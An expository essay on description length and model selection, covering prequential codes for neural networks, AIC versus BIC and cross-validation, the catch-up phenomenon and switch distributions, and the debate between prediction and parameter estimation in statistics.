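Recent work on prequential codes for neural networks goes back to Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to encode, so the training labels take about 166,000 bits in all.

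Encoding the weights of one accurate network took more than 428 million bits at standard precision, and more than 14 million even with a specialised compression method. Sending all the labels with a prequential code took only 45,300 bits, using a network that correctly classified about 93% of new photographs. Blier and Ollivier also tried a variational code, which describes the weights only approximately. It took 89,000 bits, with a network that correctly classified fewer than 70% of new photographs.

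The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to a network's complexity. For a million weights and 50,000 labels, a penalty of half of log n per parameter comes to 7.8 million bits, 47 times the number needed to send the labels with no model. The penalty formula assumes, among other things, that the data come from the model and that different parameter values give different distributions, and neural networks usually satisfy neither condition.

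The code length also distinguishes learning from memorising. A large network can fit completely random training labels with 100% accuracy, but no code fixed in advance can be expected to compress them.

Poor early forecasts may still add a lot to a large network's code length. Blier and Ollivier's best network began to forecast better than chance after about 1,000 photographs, but its accumulated code length did not fall below that of the uniform forecast until about 5,000. They shortened the code by switching between models as the data grew.

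### Regret and the generalization gap

Since Bob ends up with the trained network, Blier and Ollivier argued that the message must somehow contain a description of it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made this argument precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Repeatedly training on the same photographs, with new labels drawn from their true distribution each time, gives a probability distribution over the final weights. Weights with probability p have a description length of −log₂ p.

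Yang and colleagues prove that, if the training procedure has no randomness of its own, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights. Otherwise, the regret bounds only the information that the weights carry about the labels.

The condition requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew how training works could give them by examining the final weights. It can fail if the network fits the labels badly, or if someone could work out the labels almost exactly from the weights. For example, if every possible set of labels led to different weights, that person could identify the labels with certainty, and the network would have to give them a probability of one. Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly.

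They also derive a bound on errors on new data, but for deterministic training it always allows every answer on the new data to be wrong, because it includes the very large code length needed to describe which examples were used for training. The case for regret therefore rests mainly on their experiments, which compare regret with the generalization gap, meaning how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data.

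On CIFAR-10, they trained 540 networks with different depths, training settings, random seeds and samples of 15,000 photographs. They divided each sample into up to 40 blocks of increasing size, encoded the first with uniform forecasts, and encoded each later block with a network trained on all the earlier ones. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and the generalization gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap by log loss or classification errors. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the correlations with the gap were only 0.25 and 0.08.

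The correlations also exceeded 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three of these networks had negative regret, which cannot be a bound on any description length. Their accuracy was below 25% even on the training data.

The high correlations are less surprising given what regret measures. Regret per photograph is the average loss on photographs before the network trained on them, minus the final network's loss on its training data. The generalization gap in log loss is the final network's loss on new photographs, minus the same training loss. On CIFAR-10, the last block contained about 12% of the photographs, so part of the regret came from testing a nearly finished network on data it had not seen. The experiments support using regret to estimate the gap without a separate test set, but they are weaker evidence that networks generalize because their weights have short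 descriptions.

### The area under the loss curve

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a similar calculation to measure epiplexity, the amount of structure a model can learn from data with limited computing power. Of the models that run within the computing limit, they take the one whose two-part description of the data has the smallest expected total length, and epiplexity is the length of that model.

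To estimate it, they plot a network's loss on each new piece of data before training on it, and take the area between this curve and the final loss. For example, if the losses are 5, 3 and 2 bits on the first three pieces and 1 bit on all later ones, the area is (5 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 7 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost at once.

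Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule repeatedly updates it based on its present value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. For rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and levelled off. For rule 30, the models made no progress. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which gave a large area. All three rules are equally short to write down, so the area reflects what the network could learn rather than the length of the program that produced the data.

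Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit on a description length from another, and the result may not be an upper limit on the true difference. For example, if the true lengths are 10 and 6 bits and the limits are 11 and 9, the estimate is 2 bits when the true difference is 4. A program of the estimated length also may not be able to reproduce the network within the computing limit.

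They therefore also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from artificial data generated by a teacher network. This method gives an actual code for the student, but typically takes two to ten times as long to calculate as the area estimate. The area estimate is usually several times larger than the stricter one, but the two tend to rank data sets similarly.

Neither regret nor the area necessarily measures useful learning. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 random labels from ten categories. Its prequential code has an expected length of at least 3,322 bits, and its final loss on those labels is close to zero, so the regret is at least about 3,322 bits even though the network has learned nothing about new examples. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the final network's expected loss on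 1,000 new examples from the code length. If the network's forecasts for unseen labels are uniform both during and after training, the code length and this loss are each about 3,322 bits, so the difference is about zero.

### What the length depends on

Alice sends only the encoded labels, not the network's weights, so the code length measures how efficiently the network learned to predict the labels. It doesn't show whether any particular weight has a meaning outside the network. Someone who wants to learn a physical constant would need a separate reason to identify it with one of the model's parameters.

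The code length also depends on the training procedure. Blier and Ollivier obtained a much shorter code from the same basic network by adding altered copies of the photographs to the training data and rescaling the network's internal signals. Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate might improve the final network but make its early forecasts worse. Comparing two code lengths therefore compares training procedures as well as families of distributions.

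The order of the data can matter too. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) lists independence of order among the useful properties of predictive plug-in codes. Laplace's rule has this property only if we update it after every toss, in which case HHTHHHHTHH and HHHHHHHHTT both have a code length of 8.95 bits. If we update it just once, after five tosses, the code lengths become 8.75 and 11.28 bits, so updating less often can make the code either shorter or longer.

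Researchers use blocks because retraining a large network after every label would take too long. Shuffling the examples prevents a systematic effect of their order on average, but the result of a single run still depends on the order. The order within each example can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Given enough computing power, the networks predicted the records less accurately when the final position came first, but also learned more structure from them.

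## The rival predictive view: the accuracy of the next forecast

Accumulated log loss counts every forecast a model has made, including poor early ones based on little data. Someone who has 1,000 observations and wants to forecast the next one may see no reason to penalise a model for its tenth forecast. On the rival predictive view, we should fit each model to all the data and prefer the one with the lowest expected loss on new data from the same source. We can't observe that loss, so we have to estimate it. The two best-known estimates are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, and leave-one-out cross-validation.

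### Akaike's criterion

AIC takes a model's log loss on the data used to fit it and adds a correction for optimism. In natural units, the correction is the number of parameters. This follows from the earlier result for least squares. If the noise variance is 1, fitting k coefficients to n measurements makes the average squared error 2k/n lower on those measurements than on new ones at the same inputs. For a normal model with variance 1, log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the total over n measurements is too low by k. Many other log-likelihoods are approximately quadratic near their peak, so the gap is again about k. This gives

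AIC = −ln(highest likelihood) + k.

Many textbooks double both terms, which does not change the ranking. The argument assumes that the model is true or nearly so. If the measurements have variance v but the model assumes 1, the gap is v times as large, so the correction should be vk instead of k.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, looks similar:

BIC = −ln(highest likelihood) + (k/2) ln n.

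BIC approximates a Bayesian model's accumulated log loss, to which each parameter adds about ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations. This penalty is larger than AIC's when n is at least eight.

### Leaving one observation out

In leave-one-out cross-validation, we remove one observation, fit the model to the others, forecast the missing one and record the loss. We repeat this for every observation and add up the losses. Suppose the measurements are 1, −1 and 1, and we forecast each one with the average of the other two. The forecasts are 0, 1 and 0, so the squared errors are 1, 4 and 1. They total 6, compared with 2.67 when we fit the mean to all three measurements. A model that fixes the mean at 0 has a total of 3.

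When the sample mean is used as the prediction, each leave-one-out error is n/(n − 1) times the ordinary one. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the actual variance is v, the larger errors add about v to the total log loss. Leave-one-out therefore agrees with AIC when the model has the right variance, and makes roughly the right correction when it doesn't.

Judging models by the accuracy of their next forecast is attractive when every candidate is false, but the result still depends on the scoring rule. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, give an example in which 80% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 10. One candidate is the standard normal. The other is wrongly centred at 3 but gives more probability to extreme values. About 90% of the standard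 normal's expected log loss comes from the 20% of observations with the wide distribution, so leave-one-out cross-validation can favour the candidate with the wrong centre. Choi and colleagues replace log loss with a score that limits the penalty for any one observation.

Leave-one-out also requires forecasts that nobody made at the time. Van Erven and colleagues point out that a weather forecaster's program may be unable to forecast today's rain from tomorrow's pressure readings.

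### Two models for a mean

Suppose again that one model fixes the mean of n measurements at 0 and another leaves it free, with a variance of 1 in both. The free model's loss on the fitted data is lower by nx̄²/2. The methods differ in how large nx̄² must be before they choose the free model:

- AIC requires it to exceed 2, and leave-one-out requires about the same.
- BIC requires it to exceed ln n.
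- Accumulated log loss, with a standard normal prior for the mean, requires it to exceed (1 + 1/n) ln(n + 1).

For example, if 100 measurements average 0.18, then nx̄² is 3.24. This is below the thresholds for BIC (4.61) and accumulated loss (4.66), so both select the fixed model. AIC and leave-one-out select the free one.

If the true mean is 0.2, the fixed model's expected excess loss on the next measurement is 0.02, compared with 0.005 for the free model. BIC nevertheless chooses the fixed model 56% of the time, and AIC 28% of the time. But if the true mean is 0, AIC chooses the free model 15.7% of the time, however much data we have. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) explains that a constant penalty is too small to rule out chance fluctuations in fit.

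The table compares the two criteria. The last two columns give the largest expected squared error in the estimated mean, over all true means, as a multiple of 1/n. Always using the free model gives an expected squared error of exactly 1/n.

| n | AIC: chance of choosing the free model if the mean is 0 | BIC: same chance | AIC: worst error | BIC: worst error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 15.7% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
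| 10,000 | 15.7% | 0.24% | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7% | 0.02% | 1.7 | 7.7 |

BIC becomes ever more reliable at recognising a mean of exactly 0, but its worst error relative to 1/n keeps growing.

### The AIC-BIC dilemma

BIC and accumulated loss normally find the true model if it is a candidate. AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation often predict better when no candidate is true but larger models come ever closer to the truth. Statisticians call the choice between these strengths the AIC-BIC dilemma.

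Histograms are an example of the second case. If observations follow a smooth curve between 0 and 1, no histogram with a fixed number of bins is exactly right, but we can approximate the curve by using more bins as the data grow. A good rule is to use about the cube root of n bins for n observations, so 10 bins for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million. Van Erven and colleagues cite results suggesting that Bayesian averaging over the number of bins has an accumulated excess loss larger than the best achievable by a factor of about (log n)^(2/3). The cube-root rule achieves the best rate, but it keeps adding bins even when the true distribution is flat and one bin is enough.

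*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes a more direct failure, using pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts better but its advantage in fit stays bounded. The BIC penalty keeps growing, so the probability that BIC chooses the worse forecaster tends to one.

In the 2012 version of their paper, van Erven and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. They fitted polynomials to noisy measurements of two functions and forecast by averaging over the degrees, with weights based on each criterion. When the true function was a cubic, BIC eventually settled on degree three, while AIC often chose a higher degree even with a lot of data. AIC still had the lowest accumulated loss after all 1,000 observations, although it was the worst method over roughly the first 100. When the true function was a step, which no polynomial matches exactly, BIC and Bayesian averaging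 used much lower degrees than AIC and forecast considerably worse.

Knowing whether one of the candidate models is true is therefore not enough to tell which method will forecast better. AIC did better on the cubic because it selected a cubic sooner, and the unnecessary terms it occasionally included made its forecasts only slightly worse.

### Yang's theorem

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005, in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, that no criterion can have both strengths in full. He considered two nested linear regression models with inputs fixed in advance and normal errors of constant variance. He measured a method by the expected squared error of its fitted values at those inputs, in the worst case over the larger model's parameters. At best, this worst-case error shrinks at the rate 1/n. For any selection-consistent method it shrinks more slowly, and its ratio to 1/n grows without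 limit.

The two models for a mean show why. A consistent method must almost always choose the fixed model when the mean is 0 and n is large. Data with a mean of c/√n, for any constant c, are too similar to data with a mean of 0 for the method to behave very differently. Its probability of choosing the fixed model must therefore tend to one for these means too, which gives an error of about c²/n. Since c can be as large as we like, no fixed multiple of 1/n can bound the worst error.

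Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, adds that averaging over the models, including Bayesian averaging, does not solve the problem. He also quantifies the trade-off. If a method's probability q of wrongly choosing the larger model tends to zero, its worst error is at least of order (−ln q)/n. For BIC in the table, −ln q rises from 3.4 to 6.0 to 8.5, and the worst error rises with it from 2.8 to 5.2 to 7.7.

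Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, report that the theorem holds beyond regression, for many standard families of distributions, when the smaller model is a single distribution. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result for a different measure of the distance between distributions.

But the mean that gives the worst case changes with the sample size. For any one nonzero mean, BIC eventually chooses the free model almost every time, and its error then falls at the rate 1/n. A researcher studying one fixed quantity may care more about this than about a worst-case mean that moves closer to 0 as the data grow. Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, identify the parameter values that cause the conflict and show that consistency and the best worst-case rate are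 compatible if we exclude them. This helps only if we have some reason to think the true value is not among them.

Ding and colleagues separate the worst-case goal from asymptotic efficiency, which concerns how well a method does in the long run for one fixed source of data. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) combines efficiency with consistency by first using the data to judge whether a candidate model is likely to be true, then choosing between BIC and AIC accordingly.

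### The catch-up phenomenon

Van Erven and colleagues traced the slow progress of Bayesian methods to what they called the catch-up phenomenon. They demonstrated it on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, treating each character of the text as an observation. They compared a first-order Markov chain, which forecasts each character from the one before it, with a second-order chain, which uses the previous two. Both had uniform priors for their probabilities.

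The second-order chain can represent more of the structure of English, but it has far more parameters to estimate. In the 2012 version of the experiment, which used *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and its 84 distinct symbols, the first-order chain had 6,972 parameters and the second-order chain had 585,648.

On *Dorian Gray*, the first-order chain forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second-order chain forecast better from then on, but didn't catch up until about character 310,000. Until that point, Bayesian averaging over the two chains kept forecasting like the first-order chain. It therefore followed what was by then the worse forecaster for more than 200,000 characters, and lost about 40,000 bits as a result.

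The delay occurs because Bayesian weights depend on accumulated loss. If the chains start with equal weights, one that is 20 bits behind has a weight of about one in a million, even if it has forecast better for the last 50,000 characters. To choose a chain for the next forecast, we need to know which one is currently forecasting better, not which has the lower total loss. On *Alice*, the first-order chain led by about 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters, and the second-order chain caught up at around 58,000.

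The effect also occurs when the larger model is true and has only one more parameter. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 in the earlier pair of models. The free model has the lower expected loss once n exceeds 100, because 1/n is then less than 0.1². At that point, its accumulated loss is still about 2.6 bits higher than the other model's, and it stays higher until (ln n)/n falls below 0.01, at about 650 measurements. Between 100 and 650 measurements, a Bayesian who averages the two models tends to give more weight to the one that forecasts worse.

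### Switching between models

To avoid the delay, van Erven and colleagues proposed the switch distribution, which puts a prior on schedules instead of on models. Each schedule lists which models to use and when to switch between them. For example, one schedule might use the first-order chain for the first 100,000 characters and the second-order chain after that. Each schedule is a forecasting system, and the switch distribution averages their forecasts with weights that it updates by Bayes' theorem.

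The schedules describe changes in which model forecasts best, not necessarily changes in the source of the data. The second-order chain improves because it learns from more data, even if the author's style stays the same.

Considering so many schedules adds surprisingly little to the total loss. One prior that van Erven and colleagues recommend gives a probability of 1/4 to exactly one switch and, if there is one, a probability of 1/[t(t − 1)] to its happening at observation t. With two equally likely chains at each stage, a single switch at character 100,000 has a prior probability of about 2⁻³⁷. The average over all schedules therefore loses at most about 37 bits more than that schedule, far less than the 40,000 bits that switching saves. This prior also gives a probability of 1/2 to never switching, so the total loss is at most one bit more than that of ordinary Bayesian averaging. The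 computing time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

We can also use the switch distribution to select a model, by choosing the one most likely to be in use for the next forecast. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, for almost every value of the true model's parameters, this method is selection-consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. They also prove that, for many problems in which no candidate is true, the accumulated loss of forecasts from suitable versions of the switch distribution grows at the best achievable worst-case rate. For the histograms described above, this removes the extra logarithmic factor.

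This result appears to contradict Yang's theorem. Van Erven and colleagues suspected that both can be true because they measure error differently, but did not prove this. Yang considers the error at a single sample size n and allows the worst parameter value to change with n. Van Erven and colleagues fix the true distribution and add up the losses from the first observation to the nth. If the true mean is 0.1, choosing the fixed model does no harm when n is 10, because the free model would forecast worse. When n is 10,000, a consistent method such as BIC will almost never choose the fixed model. Choosing it is both likely and harmful only in between, at a few hundred measurements, so the mistake matters less in the total loss.

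Van der Pas and Grünwald later examined the error at a single sample size. For two nested models from the standard families they studied, the switch method's worst-case error is at most of order (ln ln n)/n, compared with (ln n)/n for BIC. At a million observations, ln ln n is 2.6 and ln n is 13.8. The switch method's rate is very close to the one that Yang's theorem rules out. Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn's simpler 1979 criterion, whose penalty is proportional to ln ln n, achieves the same rate. When the smaller model is a single distribution, switching has the advantage of also being a valid bet against that distribution, so it limits the chance of a false rejection no matter when the researcher stops collecting data.

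### Better models instead of switching

Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the catch-up phenomenon was a case of garbage in, garbage out. The limit on a gambler's winnings supports part of this complaint. If the data came from the Bayesian average's distribution, a rival chosen in advance would have a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ of beating it by 40,000 bits. If a rival does beat it by that much, the models or the priors must be badly wrong.

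In his *Discussion on the paper*, the machine-learning researcher Iain Murray notes that the second-order chain forecasts poorly after an unfamiliar pair of characters. With a uniform prior, it learns nothing about what follows "qu" from what follows "u" after other letters. Murray tried a standard language-modelling technique that fills such gaps with statistics from shorter contexts. On *Alice*, this smoothed second-order model forecast better than both of the original chains after the first few characters, so there was no catch-up phenomenon. It also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits.

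Van Erven and colleagues agree that we should use a better model if we have one, and had already called their own Markov chains crude. They reply that correct priors may be impossible to find, and that a practitioner in a hurry has to make the best use of imperfect models. Murray's result shows that the gain from switching can be small compared with the gain from a better model. It does not refute their reply, because people have spent decades working out good priors for language modelling.

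### Cross-validation of every size

Fong and Holmes's result, described earlier, connects the two predictive views. A Bayesian model's accumulated log loss is the sum of its average losses when we train on 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 observations. Leave-one-out uses only the last of these averages, multiplied by n. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* restates this as an expectation. If we randomly pick how many observations to leave out, with every number from 1 to n equally likely, and then randomly pick which ones, the expected loss per held-out observation is the accumulated loss divided by n.

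Accumulated loss is therefore a form of cross-validation that includes very small training sets. For 100 observations, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets to hold out, but a Bayesian can cover them all with a single integral. The drawback is that the first tenth of the averages come from models trained, on average, on less than 5% of the data. One of these averages uses no training data, so it measures only the quality of the prior.

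If the true mean is 0 in our pair of models, the free model's expected penalty is about (ln n)/2 in accumulated loss but only about 1/2 in leave-one-out. The leave-one-out penalty is too small to select the smaller model reliably.

Holding out more of the data helps cross-validation pick the right model. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result by Jun Shao that, for choosing between linear models, cross-validation is consistent only if the share held out tends to one. In the simulated straight-line data described earlier, with the vaguest prior, the line beat the parabola by 1.4 natural units when trained on a tenth of the data, but by only 0.2 when trained on nine tenths.

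Additional data can make cross-validation less likely to choose the better model if we divide them badly. Yang compared two versions of a standard classification method, one with two useful variables and the other with a useless third variable added. With 30 cases for training and 70 for testing, cross-validation chose the better version 83.5% of the time. When he increased the total to 900 and split the extra cases evenly between training and testing, the figure fell to 77.2%. When he used 90% of the 900 cases for testing, it rose to 97.6%. With more training data the two versions become more alike, so we need many more test cases to tell them apart.

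### The dispute over leave-one-out

In 2019 Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who work on statistics in psychology, argued that leave-one-out is unsuitable for choosing between Bayesian models because it can't accumulate strong evidence for a simple model that is exactly true. One of their examples concerns a general law. Suppose one model states that a coin always lands heads, while the other leaves θ free with a uniform prior, and all n tosses land heads. Laplace's rule gives each held-out toss a probability of n/(n + 1), so the leave-one-out likelihood ratio in favour of the law is

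(1 + 1/n)ⁿ.

This is 2.70 after 100 heads and never exceeds e (about 2.72). The Bayes factor is n + 1, which is 101 after 100 heads and keeps growing.

Aki Vehtari and colleagues replied in the same year that Gronau and Wagenmakers had not used leave-one-out as the literature recommends. They also thought statisticians should stop looking for a single number to replace their own judgement.

In this example, the small difference in leave-one-out scores correctly reflects the models' predictive accuracy. After 100 heads, Laplace's rule gives the next head a probability of 99.0%, so the two models make nearly the same forecast. But someone who wants to know whether a law holds without exception needs evidence that grows with each confirming case. Van Erven and colleagues make a similar point about regression. A scientist may mainly want to find out whether a variable is irrelevant, and leave-one-out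 can keep including an irrelevant variable no matter how much data there is.

Vehtari's caution about small differences also appears in *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026), which Vehtari co-wrote. The paper treats a difference of up to 4 natural units in the total score as a sign that two models may predict equally well. The difference in the coin example never exceeds 1, so by this standard it would not favour either model.

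### When selection is unnecessary

Riha and colleagues question whether people who want good forecasts need to select a model. They argue that the overfitting people usually choose a smaller model to avoid is often caused by the prior on the larger one.

Adding variables to a model can unintentionally turn a moderate prior opinion into a confident one. Suppose we forecast a yes-or-no outcome by logistic regression, which adds up the effects of several variables and converts the total into a probability, and we give each coefficient a standard normal prior. With one variable of typical size 1, the prior almost never implies a probability above 99% or below 1%. With 100 such variables, the total has a standard deviation of 10, and the prior gives a 65% chance to a probability that extreme.

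A predictively consistent prior avoids this because the forecasts it implies before any data are observed stay stable as the model grows. In the example, we could give each of the 100 coefficients a variance of 1/100, so the variance of the total stays at 1. Each effect is then probably small, but none has to be zero.

Riha and colleagues tested such priors on simulated data by adding variables to regression models, searching for useful variables one at a time, and fitting increasingly flexible curves. The largest model typically predicted new data at least as well as a selected smaller model, and sometimes better. When it did worse, the loss was usually negligible. They suggest checking the prior on the larger model if choosing a smaller one seems to help.

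This agrees with Murray's experience on *Alice*, where a better second-order model made the first-order one unnecessary. It also weakens the AIC-BIC dilemma for forecasters, who can avoid both criteria and the invalid intervals that selection can produce. However, the experiments covered models that add up separate effects, and a good joint prior is harder to find for more complicated models. Smaller models can still need less computation and be easier to explain. Keeping every variable also leaves open whether a particular coefficient is exactly zero, which scientists other than forecasters often need to know.

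## The case for parameters as the goal

Many scientists fit a model to learn the value of one of its parameters, such as the speed of light or the effect of a drug, and have no particular forecast to make. The British statistician David Cox observed in *Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1978) that the objective of most technical work on statistical methods is to learn about parameters, and only sometimes to predict future observations. Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, still describe inference about parameters as the standard approach.

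Defenders of parameters as the goal can argue that a parameter may keep the same value in many settings, while a forecast concerns only one. They can add that a parameter may be worth knowing even when it hardly improves a forecast.

### Small gains in accuracy

Suppose a laboratory measures a physical constant 100 times, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of σ. The average of the measurements has a standard error of σ/10. If we use the average to forecast the next measurement, the forecast error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/100), or about 1.005σ. After 10,000 measurements, the estimate of the constant is ten times more precise, with a standard error of σ/100, but the standard deviation of the forecast error has fallen by only about half a percent, to 1.00005σ.

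The same thing happens in medicine. Suppose half the patients in a randomised trial take a new drug, and 2% of them die within a month, compared with 3% of the untreated patients. A forecaster who ignores the drug gives every patient a 2.5% chance of dying. One who accounts for it has an expected log loss only 0.0007 bits lower per patient. Over 10,000 patients the gain is about 7 bits, which is roughly the log loss added by having to estimate the extra parameter. Yet if the effect is the same elsewhere, giving the drug to a million such patients would prevent 10,000 deaths.

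A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the difference between the two risks, which is the parameter the trial was designed to estimate. A predictivist could argue that log loss is the wrong penalty here and that we should score the decisions that follow from the forecasts, but the doctor's decision would still depend on that difference.

### Quantities that hold across settings

Forecasters usually assume that future observations will come from the same random system as the data. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, call this "often a formidable assumption". They suggest that a method's stability when the system changes may matter more than its optimality when the system stays the same. For example, a laboratory that buys a new instrument can still use what it learned about the speed of light, even though what it learned about the old instrument's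 errors no longer applies.

Few quantities are as stable as the speed of light. A drug's effect, for example, may vary between patients, so a randomised trial strictly gives the effect only in the patients who took part. To apply the result to others, Reid and Cox look for evidence that the effect does not vary with important patient characteristics, and for an understanding of the drug's pharmacology.

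It can also be unclear which parameter stays the same. The drug above lowers the risk of death by one percentage point, and also by a third. In a hospital where 9% of untreated patients die, the risk would fall to 8% if the difference is constant, but to 6% if the ratio is constant. Both assumptions fit the original trial equally well. We would need other evidence to choose between them, such as a trial among patients at higher risk. The claim that a parameter holds across settings is therefore partly a claim about forecasts in those settings.

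### Extrinsic and intrinsic parameters

In his interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid gave names to a distinction that Geisser had also drawn. Extrinsic parameters, such as the speed of light or the distance to the sun, have a meaning outside the model and can appear in several models. Intrinsic parameters, such as the variance of a distribution, describe only the model.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same length, with errors whose standard deviations are 1 millimetre and 3 millimetres. The length is extrinsic, so the laboratories can combine their measurements, giving each measurement from the more precise laboratory nine times the weight of one from the other. Each standard deviation describes the errors of only one instrument. If a laboratory replaces its normal distribution for the errors with one that makes extreme errors more likely, it is still estimating the same length, but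 the old standard deviation may have no counterpart in the new model.

Statisticians can disagree about whether a parameter is extrinsic or intrinsic. In Dawid's example, many would call the bias of a penny extrinsic, a real property of the coin, but for de Finetti it is intrinsic, only a way to describe someone's opinions about the tosses. Cox thought this way of treating probability could go too far. He found it "far fetched" to interpret a probability about the velocity of a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases as a statement about how someone would bet.

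Vovk asked Dawid whether, for him, extrinsic parameters exist but don't play a big role. Dawid agreed that they had not been important in his own work, but added, "that's not to say they're not important." He conceded a lot here, since he also said that prediction was all statisticians should be doing. His complaint that we never find out whether an inference about an unknown mean was right applies best to intrinsic parameters. If the two laboratories disagree about an extrinsic parameter such as a length, a better instrument may later show which was closer.

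Some extrinsic quantities will probably never be measured directly. Reid and Cox give the example of the acceleration due to gravity at sea level under Mount Everest. We know what measuring it would involve, which is enough to give it a meaning. They find it harder to say what repetition would mean in a study of literary style based on the complete works of Plato. In such cases they suggest imagining a random mechanism that produced the text, and hoping that its parameters summarise the style without its accidental features. A predictivist who rejects data-generating processes has more reason to object to these parameters than to the acceleration under Everest.

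A symbol in a model does not necessarily stand for the extrinsic quantity the scientist has in mind. Helland and colleagues note that a model can be mathematically well defined and still absurd, and that nobody has found principles that exclude every such case. The scientist has to use knowledge from outside the data to justify the connection between the symbol and the quantity.

### The two cultures

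In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman criticized the emphasis on parameters and divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume that the data come from a particular kind of random process, such as a linear regression with normal errors, and then estimate its parameters. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any rule that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

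One of Breiman's consulting projects shows why he preferred prediction as the goal. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether chemical compounds contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study each one, and it did not need to know the value of any parameter. It had the mass spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure, which record the fragments that each compound breaks into. Breiman used 25,000 of the compounds to build a decision tree, a rule that classifies cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case chosen from 1,500 possible ones. The tree was about 95% accurate on the other 5,000 compounds, both for those with chlorine and for those without.

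Breiman also argued that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism and may be wrong about how nature works. He described a study that used a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance to test whether a university paid women less than men. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that the analysts had focused on the model instead of the problem, without establishing that the data could answer the question.

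Checking a model's fit may not reveal that the model is wrong. When Breiman simulated a regression with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models that both pass the usual tests and reach different conclusions about how the variables affect the outcome. This is a serious objection to estimating parameters without testing the model's predictions. However, Breiman counted information about nature as a goal alongside prediction, and he used predictive accuracy partly to judge which model's information to trust.

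Cox and Bradley Efron replied in comments published with the article. Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box is sometimes the better choice, for example for real-time flood forecasting or short-term economic forecasting. He also agreed that the best test of a theory is whether it predicts successfully in new contexts. But many predictions concern conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how the number of cancer cases in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought that such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

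Cox wanted a model to connect with existing knowledge, to suggest how the data might have arisen, and to have main parameters that each mean something in the subject under study. It should also fit adequately, but he did not regard fit as the primary basis for choosing a model. Unlike someone who judges models by predictive accuracy, he could therefore prefer a model whose parameters answer the scientific question over one that forecasts about equally well or slightly better.

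Efron wrote that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". A post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causes. He illustrated this with data on hepatitis patients that Breiman had reanalysed. Researchers in an earlier study had repeatedly resampled the patients and rebuilt their prediction rule each time. One variable appeared in 59% of the rules, and one or the other of two more appeared in 60%. Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was important. A rule that predicts well can leave this question open, because several variables may carry much the same information.

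But Efron called estimation and testing a form of prediction. If drug A does better than drug B in 20 patients, estimation and testing address whether it would still do better in all possible patients. He returned to the subject in his 2020 essay *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, which Mad (Data) Scientist's *Efron Updates breiman’s “two cultures” essay* presents as an update of Breiman's.

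Two later commentators sided with Cox and Efron on the goal of modelling. Looking back after 20 years in *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass thought Breiman's observations were important and timely, but objected that by making prediction primary and explanation secondary, Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole. According to the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), Cox and Efron were pointing out in their comments that Breiman had neglected causes.

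### Explaining and predicting

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) examines how the two goals lead to different models. She defines "explanatory modelling" as fitting statistical models to test theories about causes, and "predictive modelling" as using any method to forecast new observations.

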